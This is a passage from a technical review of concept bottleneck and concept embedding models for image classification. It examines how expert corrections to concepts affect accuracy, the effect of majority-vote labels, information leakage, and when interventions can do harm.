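The majority vote that Koh and colleagues took within each species removes many of the crowdworkers' mistakes, but it also removes real differences between birds. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts and a few have white ones, but after the vote the dataset records black underparts for all of them. Shin and colleagues found that the model tended to label the white-bellied birds correctly only when it wrongly described their underparts as black. For these birds, the oracle's "correction" can improve accuracy by replacing a true description with a false one, and a person who entered what they saw could make the prediction worse. Shin and colleagues warn that the same procedure would be unfair if the concepts included race or gender. If most doctors in a dataset were white, a model might recognize an Asian doctor only after someone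 "corrected" the person's race to white.

Voting also affects the test for ordinary birds. Each species has a unique list of 112 values. In principle, eight yes-or-no answers are enough to tell 200 species apart, since they have 256 possible combinations. The oracle gets the "true" values for a photograph by looking up the list for the bird's species, which is the answer the model is supposed to find. Each concept it corrects gives the model more of the species' list.

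Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a linear classifier on the species-level lists of 112 concepts, and it identified 100% of the birds. Saralajew and colleagues used the same concepts but trained classifiers on the values that workers had recorded for each photograph, and the best of three types reached 37.5%. The perfect score after full correction therefore comes largely from how the labels were made. Almost any predictor that had learned to match the lists to the species would achieve it.

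The individual labels are noisy, and Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a reference point rather than a ceiling. But noise is probably not the whole explanation. The individual labels agree with the species lists in about 82% of cases, and in only 84% for the labels that workers were most sure of. Some of the disagreement comes from hidden body parts and from differences between males and females or between plumages.

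Shin and colleagues also ran the bird test without the majority vote. Corrections in random order or by uncertainty didn't reduce the error. Even the unattainable largest-error rule helped less than before, and the error began to rise again after about 10 corrections. This model had a more flexible, two-layer predictor, so the failure isn't simply due to a linear predictor. This is a serious problem for the standard bird experiment, because its main finding disappears when the labels describe the individual bird. Real experts might still help, since the oracle in this version repeats every mistake the crowdworkers made. A careful birdwatcher would make fewer mistakes but wouldn't give every bird of a species the same labels, as the majority vote does, so a realistic curve probably lies between the curves with and without the vote.

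Species-level labels also change what the encoder learns. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept score from small patches of the image, so they could see where the evidence came from. When they trained it on species-level labels, the strongest evidence lay near the correct part in 80% of cases for head concepts, but only 18% for body concepts. The model mostly used the head to judge the body, wings and tail, because the head identifies the species and the species determines all the labels. When they trained it on individual labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. After species-level training, a person who looks at the tail to correct its colour may therefore be replacing a value that the model based on the head.

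Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), another common benchmark, has the same problem. It contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and each kind has one fixed list of 85 concepts. Marcou and colleagues report that a linear classifier that receives these lists also scores 100%.

Training on wrong labels can do further damage. Penaloza and colleagues point out that even routine cropping creates wrong labels, because a crop may cut off a bird's wing while the label still describes its colour. When they flipped concept labels at random during training, ordinary CBMs gained much less from later corrections. Their own method updates the model less strongly on labels that may be wrong. Models trained with it lost little on images of birds and faces until about 40% of the labels were flipped.

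### Letting one correction change others

In a standard CBM, correcting one concept doesn't change the others. If a birdwatcher confirms that a bird is mainly yellow, the model doesn't raise its estimate that the crown is yellow too. Several newer methods use each correction to update related concepts as well.

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this with a multivariate normal distribution. For each image, the encoder produces a mean logit for every concept, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how the concepts vary together. When an expert corrects the concepts in a set S, the means of the remaining concepts R become

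μ̄_R = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η_S − μ_S),

where η_S contains the new logits of the corrected concepts. Suppose the logit for "mainly yellow" is −1 and the logit for "yellow crown" is −0.5, with a variance of 1 for the first and a covariance of 0.6 between them. If the expert's answer moves the first logit to 2, it has risen by 3. The second then rises by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, to 1.3. In terms of probability, the estimate for a yellow crown goes from about 0.38 to about 0.79, although the expert never mentioned the crown.

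The choice of the new logit matters more here than in a standard CBM. Under the percentile method from 2020, "present" might correspond to a logit of 2. If the model had already predicted a logit of 3, an expert confirming the concept would lower it, and the related concepts would move in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore only allow shifts towards the expert's answer. They also keep the new value within a 99% confidence region around the model's original estimate from the image, so that one answer can't completely override that estimate.

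Their models improved faster than standard CBMs on birds, on artificial data and on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images. The advantage was clearest after a few corrections, which is the most realistic case. Another AI model supplied the "true" concept values for CIFAR-10, so this test shows how well the method responds to that model's judgments.

*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a small neural network instead of a formula. After each correction, the network revises its estimates of the concepts that the expert hasn't checked and keeps the expert's values fixed. The revised estimates then determine which concept the expert should check next. On the bird dataset, a sequential CBM reached its final accuracy of 93.9% after corrections to about 16 concept groups with realignment and about 24 without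 it. On AwA2, it reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19. Both versions chose concepts by uncertainty, so the selection rule doesn't explain the difference.

The paper's introduction reports a larger reduction, of over 70%, in the corrections needed to reach a target, but that figure is for the concept estimates. On AwA2, the concept loss fell to a tenth of its original value after about 16 corrections with realignment and more than 60 without. In the examples above, realignment reduced the corrections needed to reach a target accuracy on the final label by 33% to 37%.

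The majority vote may account for part of even these savings. If all birds of a species have identical labels, a few answers that identify the species also determine every other concept, and a network that learns these relationships can fill in the rest. The same is true of AwA2. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled individually, realignment reduced the overall concept loss by about 4%, compared with 53% on the birds and 73% on AwA2. Singhi and colleagues attribute the small gain to CelebA's few and noisy concepts (they used eight), which is also plausible. A test on the birds' individual labels would help decide between the explanations.

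### Whether the rival got the same help

A model that spreads corrections to related concepts usually beats one that doesn't, but an ordinary CBM might do as well if it could spread them too. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) tested this on the birds in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. They froze a trained CBM and trained only a small extra module to predict the covariances. The area under the intervention curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.955 for the ordinary CBM, 0.968 for the same CBM with the module, and 0.967 for a stochastic model trained from scratch. Training the module took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours for the full model.

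So on this measure, the stochastic model's whole advantage came from passing corrections on to other concepts, and an existing CBM could gain the same advantage with little extra work. But the area covers all 112 corrections, and after only a few of them the model trained from scratch was still ahead.

The training scheme can matter more than the new component. On bird data, Singhi and colleagues found that realignment increased the area under a sequential CBM's accuracy curve from 2,461 to 2,511 (they use a different scale). An independent CBM with the same encoder and no realignment reached 2,653. Training the predictor on true concepts, which Koh and colleagues had already done in 2020, therefore brought almost four times the gain of realignment. Adding realignment to the independent CBM raised the area slightly, to 2,678. On AwA2 the two changes helped about equally, and on CelebA only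 realignment helped.

Researchers also disagree about how to train the baseline models they compare against. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number, and their usual training includes simulated corrections. Vandenhirtz and colleagues omitted these corrections when they used such a model as a baseline, because they hadn't trained any of the other models for corrections. This makes the training more equal, but it also makes the baseline weaker than the version its designers recommend. To choose between the two methods, a reader would also need results for the full version.

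Marcou and colleagues compared concept embedding models with their own residual version of the stochastic model, and included the simulated corrections in the comparison. The residual version adds 20 unnamed variables to carry information that the named concepts lack. These variables form a side channel, a path to the predictor that doesn't pass through the named concepts. Corrections spread to the unnamed variables through the covariance matrix, and an extra training term penalizes wrong labels when all the named concepts are correct.

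They cut the bird list from 112 concepts to 22 to make it incomplete. Before any corrections, the ordinary stochastic model identified 49.0% of the birds, a black-box network 64.8% and the residual model 68.2%. The residual model reached 64.4% without the extra training term, so most of its lead over the ordinary stochastic model came from the added variables. With all 22 concepts corrected, the residual model with the extra training term exceeded 90%, while a linear classifier that received only the 22 true values reached 84.9%.

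When the researchers increased the number of unnamed variables from 20 to 500, the full version responded to corrections much as before. In the version without the extra training term, each correction improved the concept estimates about as much as in the full version but barely changed accuracy on the birds.

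## Concept embeddings: true corrections, false corrections and training for correction

An ordinary CBM loses accuracy if its concept list lacks some of the information that determines the label, unless the missing information leaks into the concept scores. Correcting a score then erases the information that leaked into it. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) proposed a design that keeps this extra information when a concept is corrected. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with an embedding (a vector of numbers) instead of a single score.

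### Two vectors for each concept

An image network first turns the photograph into a numerical summary. From this summary, the CEM computes two vectors for each concept: ĉᵢ⁺, which represents the concept as present, and ĉᵢ⁻, which represents it as absent. A scoring function reads both vectors and estimates the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors in proportion to that probability:

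ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻.

The task predictor, a single linear layer, receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. In the bird experiments each vector has 16 numbers, so the predictor gets 1,792 numbers in total from the 112 concepts. All the parts train jointly on the label and the concepts.

To correct a concept, the expert sets p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0, which leaves only one of the two vectors. Suppose the vectors had just two numbers each, and the half-hidden cardinal's crest vectors were (1.0, 0.8) for "present" and (0.0, 0.4) for "absent". With a crest probability of 0.3, the predictor receives

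0.3 × (1.0, 0.8) + 0.7 × (0.0, 0.4) = (0.30, 0.52).

Once the birdwatcher confirms the crest, the label predictor receives (1.0, 0.8). A waxwing also has a crest, but its photograph might produce the "present" vector (1.0, −0.6). An ordinary CBM uses the same number for a confirmed crest in both birds, whereas the CEM can still distinguish them by the 0.8 and the −0.6 because it computed the vectors from the photographs.

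A correction in a CEM therefore sets the probability but not the vector that the probability selects, so the label can still depend on the image even when every concept is corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) caution in *Learning to Receive Help* that a concept intervention is not the same as an intervention in a causal model.

Noisy photographs make this dependence visible. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues added random specks to test images and corrected the concepts as usual. An ordinary CBM reached the same accuracy on clean and noisy images, because after correction its predictor received only the true values. A CEM was significantly less accurate on the noisy images. The expert's answers were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the image. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. It matters in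 practice because a doctor's corrections would be most useful on a noisy scan. *V-CEM* (2025) proposes a remedy in which a correction completely overrides the vector's dependence on the image.

### Corrections during training

Ordinary training does little to prepare a CEM for corrections. If the model gives a crested bird a crest probability of 0.1, the "present" vector makes up only a tenth of the mixture, so the label has little influence on how that vector develops. But a correction would make the model use that vector. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes embedding-based models trained on concept labels as typically resistant to interventions unless given specialized training.

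The 2022 paper's solution is RandInt, short for random interventions. At each training step, each concept's probability p̂ᵢ has a 25% chance of being replaced with the true value. If the true value is 1, the "absent" vector drops out of the mixture and the label error adjusts only the "present" vector. The predictor thus trains regularly on the kind of input an expert will give it. On the birds, a higher rate of random corrections slightly reduced accuracy without an expert but made the model much more responsive to an expert's corrections. The improvement levelled off at a rate of around 25%.

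### Supplying the true values

In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested CEMs on the birds, with all 112 concepts, and on CelebA faces, with an incomplete set of concepts. For the faces, they took eight yes-or-no attributes and made each of the 256 possible combinations a class, but gave the models only six of the attributes as concepts. Even when all six concept values are correct, four classes remain possible.

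The 2023 paper repeated both tests and added a bird task with only 22 concepts. It corrected groups of related concepts in random order. The table gives the percentage of correct labels after none, a quarter and all of the corrections.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts: none | A quarter | All | Birds, 22 concepts: none | All | Faces, 6 concepts: none | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM, probabilities | 75.0 | 83.2 | 96.4 | 59.7 | 76.7 | 24.2 | 29.4 |
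| Joint CBM, logits | 78.2 | 81.8 | 95.0 | 68.4 | 65.3 | 23.9 | 30.8 |
| Independent CBM | 60.3 | 80.0 | 99.0 | 44.8 | 69.5 | 24.3 | 29.4 |
| Sequential CBM | 53.4 | 65.4 | 82.8 | 40.0 | 58.2 | 24.5 | 31.0 |
| CEM | 79.0 | 84.1 | 96.8 | 75.5 | 91.5 | 31.0 | 48.1 |

With the complete list, the independent CBM starts almost 19 points behind the CEM, overtakes it by the halfway point and finishes ahead. With the incomplete lists, the CEM leads both before and after the corrections. Its lead over every CBM grows on the faces. On the birds with 22 concepts, its lead grows over the CBM that passes on logits but shrinks over the other three.

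Some of these baselines look weak, though. The independent and sequential bird models of Koh and colleagues both labeled about 76% of the birds correctly before any corrections, compared with 60% and 53% here. The different encoder may not explain the gap, since the joint models here are only a few points below their 2020 counterpart. The independent CBM with a linear predictor also looks weak on the 22-concept task. With every concept corrected, it is a linear classifier on the true values, and it reached 69.5%, while Marcou and colleagues got 84.9% from a linear classifier with 22 true values. They may have kept a different 22 concepts, but against their figure the CEM's lead shrinks from 22 points to less than 7.

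On the faces, the CEM can use the image to choose between the four remaining classes, which ordinary CBMs can't do after a full correction. But if the two missing attributes tend to occur with some of the listed ones, a better predictor could also have guessed them from the six true values. The gap of 17 points or more may therefore overstate what the image contributes.

In the 2022 experiments, the CEM was more accurate than a black-box baseline of the same size even before any corrections, with 77.1% against 73.4% on the birds and 30.6% against 26.8% on the faces. However, the baseline had not trained on the concept labels, and in the 2020 experiments a network that learned the concepts only as a side task also beat the standard one. The 2023 comparison includes no black-box network.

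### Supplying false values

In a false-value intervention, the experimenter sets a concept to a value known to be wrong. This test helps to interpret a flat intervention curve. If the encoder already predicts every concept correctly, true values change nothing, but false ones should make the predictions worse. If the predictor ignores the concepts, neither should have any effect.

The 2022 experiments include a hybrid CBM, which passes its predictor both ordinary concept scores and a side channel of numbers that have no concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave it as many numbers in total as the CEM. Replacing its concept scores with true values barely improved its predictions, and false values barely harmed them. This could not have been predicted from its accuracy, since its concept accuracy was similar to that of the other models and its task accuracy on the faces was almost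 as high as the CEM's, 30.2% against 30.6%.

A model can also be unresponsive to corrections when each concept has its own vector. In tests on synthetic robots, Skirzyński and colleagues traced the failure of one such model, ProbCBM, to the fixed vectors it substitutes for a corrected concept. The model learns these vectors only to match its concept detector, and those for "present" and "absent" ended up nearly identical, so switching between them hardly changed what the predictor received.

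When the researchers supplied false concept values, ordinary CBMs lost accuracy quickly, while the CEM tolerated a few before its accuracy declined. The 2022 paper presents this as an advantage, since human experts make mistakes, and suggests that a wrongly chosen vector still carries useful information about the label. In the crest example, entering "absent" for the cardinal gives the predictor (0.0, 0.4), and the 0.4 may still indicate a cardinal. But a model that tolerates wrong values also depends less on the values it is given. This tolerance can therefore make a CEM more useful as a tool while also being evidence that its decisions don't closely follow its stated concepts.

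Huang and colleagues tested true and false values on two bird models, a CEM and their own model, which is a CBM with an extra training term that encourages image features to form groups that respond alike. Their model responded more than the CEM, and true values helped it almost as much as they helped an ordinary CBM. The pattern was similar on AwA2 and CelebA. They argue that a larger capacity would not explain why false values hurt their model more, and that less information probably bypasses its concepts. They warn against treating this responsiveness as a direct causal measurement of leakage.

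Reversing a "curved beak" score would cause mistakes even if the score actually tracked the species. A drop in accuracy under false values therefore shows that the predictor uses the score, but not that the score describes the beak. A model can also respond strongly to both true and false corrections and still have a lot of leakage, as CEMs did when researchers trained them more intensively for corrections.

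### IntCEM and its learned policy

In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argued that concept-based models often respond poorly to corrections because training does not reward them for responding well. RandInt exposes a model to corrections during training, but it penalizes a wrong label equally whether the model has received one correction or twenty. It also chooses which concepts to correct at random, whereas an expert would spend time on the most useful ones.

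The intervention-aware model IntCEM has the same concept vectors and predictor as a CEM, but adds a small network, the policy ψ, that chooses which concept to correct next. Earlier policies follow hand-designed rules, while ψ is trained with the rest of the model.

A training step begins with a few random corrections. The program then picks a number T, which is at most six, and makes T further corrections. Before each one, ψ receives the current concept vectors and a record of which concepts already have their true values, and it selects the next. The loss has three parts:

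L = λ_roll L_roll + L_pred + λ_concept L_concept.

L_concept penalizes wrong concept estimates, as in other jointly trained models. L_pred penalizes wrong labels both before and after the T corrections:

L_pred = (E_start + γᵀ E_end) / (1 + γᵀ).

E_start and E_end are the initial and final label errors, and γ is 1.1. After six corrections, the final error counts about 1.8 times as much as the initial one, so training penalizes label errors more heavily when the model has received more corrections.

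L_roll trains the policy to imitate Skyline, a rule that Chauhan and colleagues introduced. Skyline picks the concept whose true value would give the correct label the highest probability. This requires the correct label, which is available during training but not in practice. ψ learns to predict Skyline's choices from the concept vectors alone.

Before any corrections, IntCEM was about as accurate as the CEM on the birds and about 7 points more accurate on the faces. With three quarters of the groups corrected, IntCEM reached 99.0% on the birds even though the groups were chosen at random. A CEM reached 97.0% with the same number chosen by Skyline, so a better order of correction could not have made the CEM as accurate as IntCEM.

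### Separating the architecture from the training

An ordinary CBM and an IntCEM differ in at least three ways: how they represent concepts, whether they train with simulated corrections, and how they choose concepts to correct. If IntCEM's curve is higher, any of these could be responsible.

The choice of concepts at test time is the easiest explanation to rule out, because the researchers applied the same selection rules to IntCEM and CEM, and IntCEM stayed ahead under all of them. For example, when they corrected a quarter of the bird concept groups in order of uncertainty, IntCEM reached 93.4% and CEM reached 88.6%.

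The learned policy mattered less at this stage. The paper describes it as equal to or better than CooP, a rule Chauhan and colleagues designed by hand, but the results only partly support this. On the birds, after a quarter of the corrections, IntCEM reached 94.1% with its own policy and 94.7% with CooP. On the faces, it reached 47.6% with its own policy and 50.7% with CooP. The learned policy did better on a task that involved adding handwritten digits. It is also faster, taking about 2.9 milliseconds per query on the birds against 4.8 for CooP, but this difference is negligible if a person needs most of a second to supply the answer.

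The policy might still matter during training, because it determines which corrections the model is trained on. To test this, the researchers trained a version of IntCEM with randomly chosen corrections. All three models below received corrections in random order at test time, so only their training differs.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts: a quarter | All | Birds, 22 concepts: a quarter | All | Faces: a quarter | All |
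|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 84.1 | 96.8 | 77.8 | 91.5 | 33.3 | 48.1 |
| IntCEM, random training corrections | 88.5 | 99.9 | 78.2 | 96.0 | 33.5 | 53.4 |
| IntCEM, learned policy | 88.5 | 99.9 | 78.3 | 96.5 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

On both bird tasks, the learned policy made almost no difference, so nearly all of IntCEM's lead over the CEM there must come from the rest of its training, chiefly the loss that compares labels before and after corrections. On the face images, removing the policy eliminated about 17 of the 22 points of the final lead. The paper's conclusion that learning a policy during training brings a significant boost therefore depends on the face results.

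Even there, training the policy apparently changed the concept vectors as well as teaching the policy to choose a good order. When the researchers raised λ_roll on the faces from 0.1 to 5, IntCEM's accuracy before any corrections rose from 30.7% to 38.1%.

The effect of the vectors is harder to separate from the effect of the simulated corrections. Both papers tested this by giving ordinary CBMs the same training. RandInt slightly improved ordinary CBMs on the birds and made them worse on the faces. A CEM trained without RandInt was much less responsive to corrections than one trained with it. On the 22-concept bird task, IntCEM's loss did not help CBMs that pass on probabilities. CBMs that pass on logits improved after many corrections, but their results varied widely between training runs.

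The 2023 paper explains why the concept embedding architecture and training with simulated corrections depend on each other. In an ordinary CBM, a correction replaces the concept score with a constant, so the label error can't propagate back through that score to the encoder. In a CEM, the correction selects a vector that the encoder computed, so the label error can still propagate back and improve that vector. Simulated corrections can then teach the encoder to produce vectors that work well after a correction. It would therefore make little sense to divide the gain between the architecture and the training.

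Ordinary CBMs can also be trained for corrections, through independent training, in which the predictor is trained only on true concepts. The 2022 paper points out that RandInt in a CBM comes to resemble independent training as the rate of random corrections approaches 100%. A comparison of a CEM trained with RandInt against only joint CBMs therefore leaves out the CBM best prepared for the test, the independently trained one, which beat the CEM on the complete bird list.

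The hybrid CBM is another control because its predictor receives as many numbers as the CEM's. Even with RandInt, it performed far worse than the CEM after corrections. Extra capacity alone therefore doesn't make a model responsive to corrections. It also matters that the additional information belongs to particular concepts and changes when someone corrects them.

Other comparisons do not separate the effects of architecture and training. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that its model gained less task accuracy from corrections than an ordinary CBM or a CEM trained with RandInt, and attributes this to the strict bottlenecks of those two models. But a CEM does not have a strict bottleneck, because information from the image remains after a correction. Its training with random corrections is at least as plausible an explanation for its larger gain.

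### Responsive models that still leak

IntCEM's training makes it respond to false concept values as well as true ones, so it lacks the tolerance for errors that the 2022 paper praised in CEMs. Its accuracy fell drastically after just a few false values, and fell further when its own policy chose the concepts. That policy selects influential concepts, where a mistake presumably does the most damage.

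IntCEM therefore depends heavily on its concepts by the two-way test. Yet when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured how much each concept's representation reveals about other concepts, IntCEM scored highest in four of five tasks. On the bird task it scored 45.9%, compared with 42.5% for the CEM and 21.0% for a joint CBM that passes on probabilities. A steep intervention curve therefore does not prove that leakage is low, even if false values produce an equally steep decline.

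The researchers suggest that leakage may be a healthy by-product in models that can use it after a correction, though it may also make the concepts harder to interpret. Not all leakage seems useful, since in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, IntCEM was among the models whose results improved most when training penalized excess information from the image.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced MixCEM in 2025. It gives each concept a fixed pair of vectors, the same for every image, plus an adjustment computed from the image. The adjustment shrinks when the model is uncertain about the concept, which often happens with noisy images. An extra training term penalizes wrong label predictions when the predictor receives only the fixed vectors, selected according to the true concepts.

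This term provided much of the benefit of simulated corrections. On clean images, MixCEM matched or beat IntCEM without IntCEM's computationally demanding training sequences, and adding random corrections during training helped MixCEM far less than it helps a CEM. MixCEM stayed highly responsive to corrections even when trained with no penalty for wrong concept predictions. A model can therefore respond strongly to an expert's answers even if its training never directly rewards it for predicting those answers correctly by itself.

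## When correcting a concept makes the prediction worse

Correcting a concept can increase a model's error, even though it gives the model more accurate information. Koh and colleagues saw a slight increase in the x-ray model they trained with λ = 0.01, and Shin and colleagues saw one in their joint and sequential models on the SkinCon photographs. The usual explanation is leakage.

### Information that a true value erases

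In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues gave each x-ray model only one concept. They also trained a reference predictor on the true value of that concept. A CBM that passes on only the concept should do no better than this reference. The errors below are root mean square errors on the 0-to-3 grade.

| Model | One concept, best of ten | One concept, worst of ten | All ten concepts |
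|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Reference (true values) | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with only one concept predicted the grade almost as well as a model with all ten, whichever concept it had. With one of the concepts, its error was 0.44, against 0.80 for a reference predictor trained on true readings of that concept. A single sign of arthritis can't determine the grade that closely, so the joint model must have encoded other evidence about the grade in the concept's score. Replacing that score with a radiologist's true reading would remove the extra evidence, and the joint model would then be unlikely to do better than the reference.

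The sequential models had slightly lower error than the reference for nine of the ten concepts and equal error for the other, though Margeloiu and colleagues describe them as similar to the reference. An encoder's estimate of 1.4 for a bone spur carries more information than a radiologist's reading of 1, even if nobody trained the encoder to predict the grade.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) isolated this effect with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images included no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always false and should have been useless. The researchers trained the encoder first, without the odd-or-even labels, and then trained the predictor on its output. The model was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the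 encoder's probabilities varied with the digit's shape.

Correcting both concepts would set both scores to 0 for every image, so the predictor would receive the same input and give the same answer each time. Accuracy would fall from 69% to 50%, even though every correction was correct.

Researchers call scores like these soft, and yes-or-no values hard. Rounding soft scores to hard ones removes much of the leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding lowered accuracy to about 50% on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. The own-answer control uses the same idea. But Mahinpei and colleagues warn that hard values can still leak, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image.

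Leakage gets worse when the concept list is incomplete. In another of their tests, the label was 1 if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model was given only two of them. When exactly one of those two is true, the label depends entirely on the missing concept. A network that received the correct values of the two concepts had an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999, because its scores for both concepts also carried information about the third. Adding an unlabeled slot for the missing concept did not reliably remove that information from the other two scores.

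Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that training the predictor on the encoder's probabilities instead of true concepts improves its label predictions but makes the concepts less accurate and harder to intervene on. They name an insufficient concept set as one cause of leakage.

### An error flag that stays on

A correction can also make the prediction worse when the extra information remains after the correction. In a hypothetical example, a bird is labelled a "cardinal" exactly when it has a crest, and the encoder gets the crest wrong in 10% of photographs. The model also has a side channel that carries only a flag, which comes on whenever the encoder is wrong. The predictor has learned to repeat the crest value when the flag is off and to reverse it when the flag is on.

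| Photographs | Crest value from the encoder | Flag | Answer before correction | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | Off | Right | Right |
| 10% | Wrong | On | Right, because reversed | Wrong, because reversed |

Before correction, the model's predictions are all correct. An expert then corrects the 10% of crest values that are wrong. The flag stays on for those photographs because the side channel still receives the same image, so the predictor reverses values that are now right. Prediction accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, while concept accuracy rises from 90% to 100%.

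Ordinary training doesn't discourage this arrangement because it only rewards correct predictions made from the encoder's own estimates. A real side channel is unlikely to contain such a clear flag, but a predictor trained on the concept scores and the side channel together can still learn how the two usually combine, including how the encoder's mistakes correlate with other features of the image. A correction changes the scores but not the side channel, so the two may no longer combine in the way the predictor learned.

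### Whether there was a bottleneck to begin with

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the definition of a CBM. The architecture of a standard CBM forms a bottleneck, but training only requires the crest score to be good enough to predict the crest. The score can also contain other information, and in principle a single score could encode the whole image.

This also undermines the percentile method, which is a workaround for inverting the logistic function. By Bayes' rule, the scores that go with "crest present" also depend on how scores are distributed across images, and the inversion ignores that distribution.

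Their alternative, the minimal CBM, adds a training penalty for any difference between a concept's score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If the penalty works perfectly, all crested birds get the same crest score, so the score contains no other information about the bird. The penalty also determines which value to enter when correcting a score, because the model has trained towards those two values.

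Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage directly by leaving some properties out of the concept list. They trained one classifier to guess an omitted property from the true concepts, and another to guess it from the true concepts plus the model's scores. Any advantage of the second classifier must come from the scores. On MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects, an ordinary CBM's scores removed 28% of the uncertainty about an omitted property that was relevant to the label and 7% of the uncertainty about one that was irrelevant to it. With the strongest penalty, both figures fell to zero.

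Task accuracy on MPI3D fell too, from 99.9% to 24.9%, because nearly all of the ordinary CBM's success had depended on information outside its concepts. On the bird photographs, accuracy fell much less, from 77.6% to 73.5%, but the strongest penalty only reduced leakage from 3.8% to 2.4%. The researchers say the lost accuracy shouldn't count against their model, because it shows the predictions rely less on information outside the concepts. That is reasonable if the purpose is to explain predictions through the listed concepts, but the lost accuracy still matters to a hospital that wants the right diagnosis.

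### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance everything a task will need. A model without leakage can't use what the list omits, so designers have to accept either a less accurate model or one in which information beyond the listed concepts reaches the predictor.

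He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They use mutual information, written I(A; B | C), which is the amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C. Let Y be the label, X the image, C the true concepts, Ĉ the model's concept scores and Z the extra information. For a model with a separate side channel, the conditions are:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The extra information includes everything in the image that helps to predict the label and that the true concepts lack.
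- Localization: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all concepts except i. The score for a concept contributes as much about the label, given everything else the predictor receives, as the true concept would.

Localization is meant to ensure that a correction changes the part of the representation where the concept is, instead of a duplicate that the predictor ignores. It is hard to train for directly. For sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under idealized assumptions, it's enough to minimize the label error when every concept has its true value:

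L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after a full correction. The training loss is the usual loss plus this term. In a strict CBM with soft scores, adding the term amounts to independent training, but it also works for models with a side channel.

He tested this on the birds with only 22 concepts. One of the models was a hybrid CBM with a side channel of 500 unlabeled numbers. Without the new term, corrections didn't improve it. With the term, it identified 73.3% of the birds before any corrections, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM, and its concept predictions were about as good as the independent CBM's. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent CBM was with all 22 concepts corrected, so the image was still contributing useful information after the expert's answers.

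For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each of the two predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as for two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the new term, only 2.0 were the same. He concludes that the hybrid uses its concepts much as the independent model does. This is weaker evidence than the intervention curve, because the hybrid has 522 inputs, and hundreds of small weights can together matter more than five large ones.

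The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, a separate variable to carry information that the concepts lack, so that the concept scores can stay free of it. That would be a hybrid CBM with stricter scores. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can help a model exploit accidental patterns in its training data, though he treats this as a problem of neural networks in general. He also says that benign leakage is necessary for an accurate and correctable model but doesn't guarantee one, because the result also depends on the predictor.

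The error flag shows why that qualification matters. If "cardinal" and "not a cardinal" are equally common, and the encoder errs equally often on both, the model with the flag meets both conditions exactly. Sufficiency holds because the crest alone determines the label, so the image adds no further information about it. Localization holds because, once the flag is known, the crest score determines the label just as the true crest value would. Corrections still lower the model's accuracy by 10 points.

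### A proof that correction can do harm

Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, turned this gap into a theorem about incomplete concept lists. They first define harm. Let R_S be the model's expected loss on the label after an expert corrects the concepts in a set S, with the side channel unchanged. The intervention harm is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

the expected loss after correction minus the expected loss before it. A correction is harmful if η(S) is above zero. Harm is partial if S contains some of the concepts, and full if it contains them all.

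Their proof uses a label Y = C + bU, where C is a known concept and U is an omitted factor, both 0 or 1. In this example, b = 3. The side channel carries a signal Z instead of U. Z is 0 if U matches the encoder's concept value and 1 if it doesn't. The predictor works out U by comparing Z with the concept value it receives.

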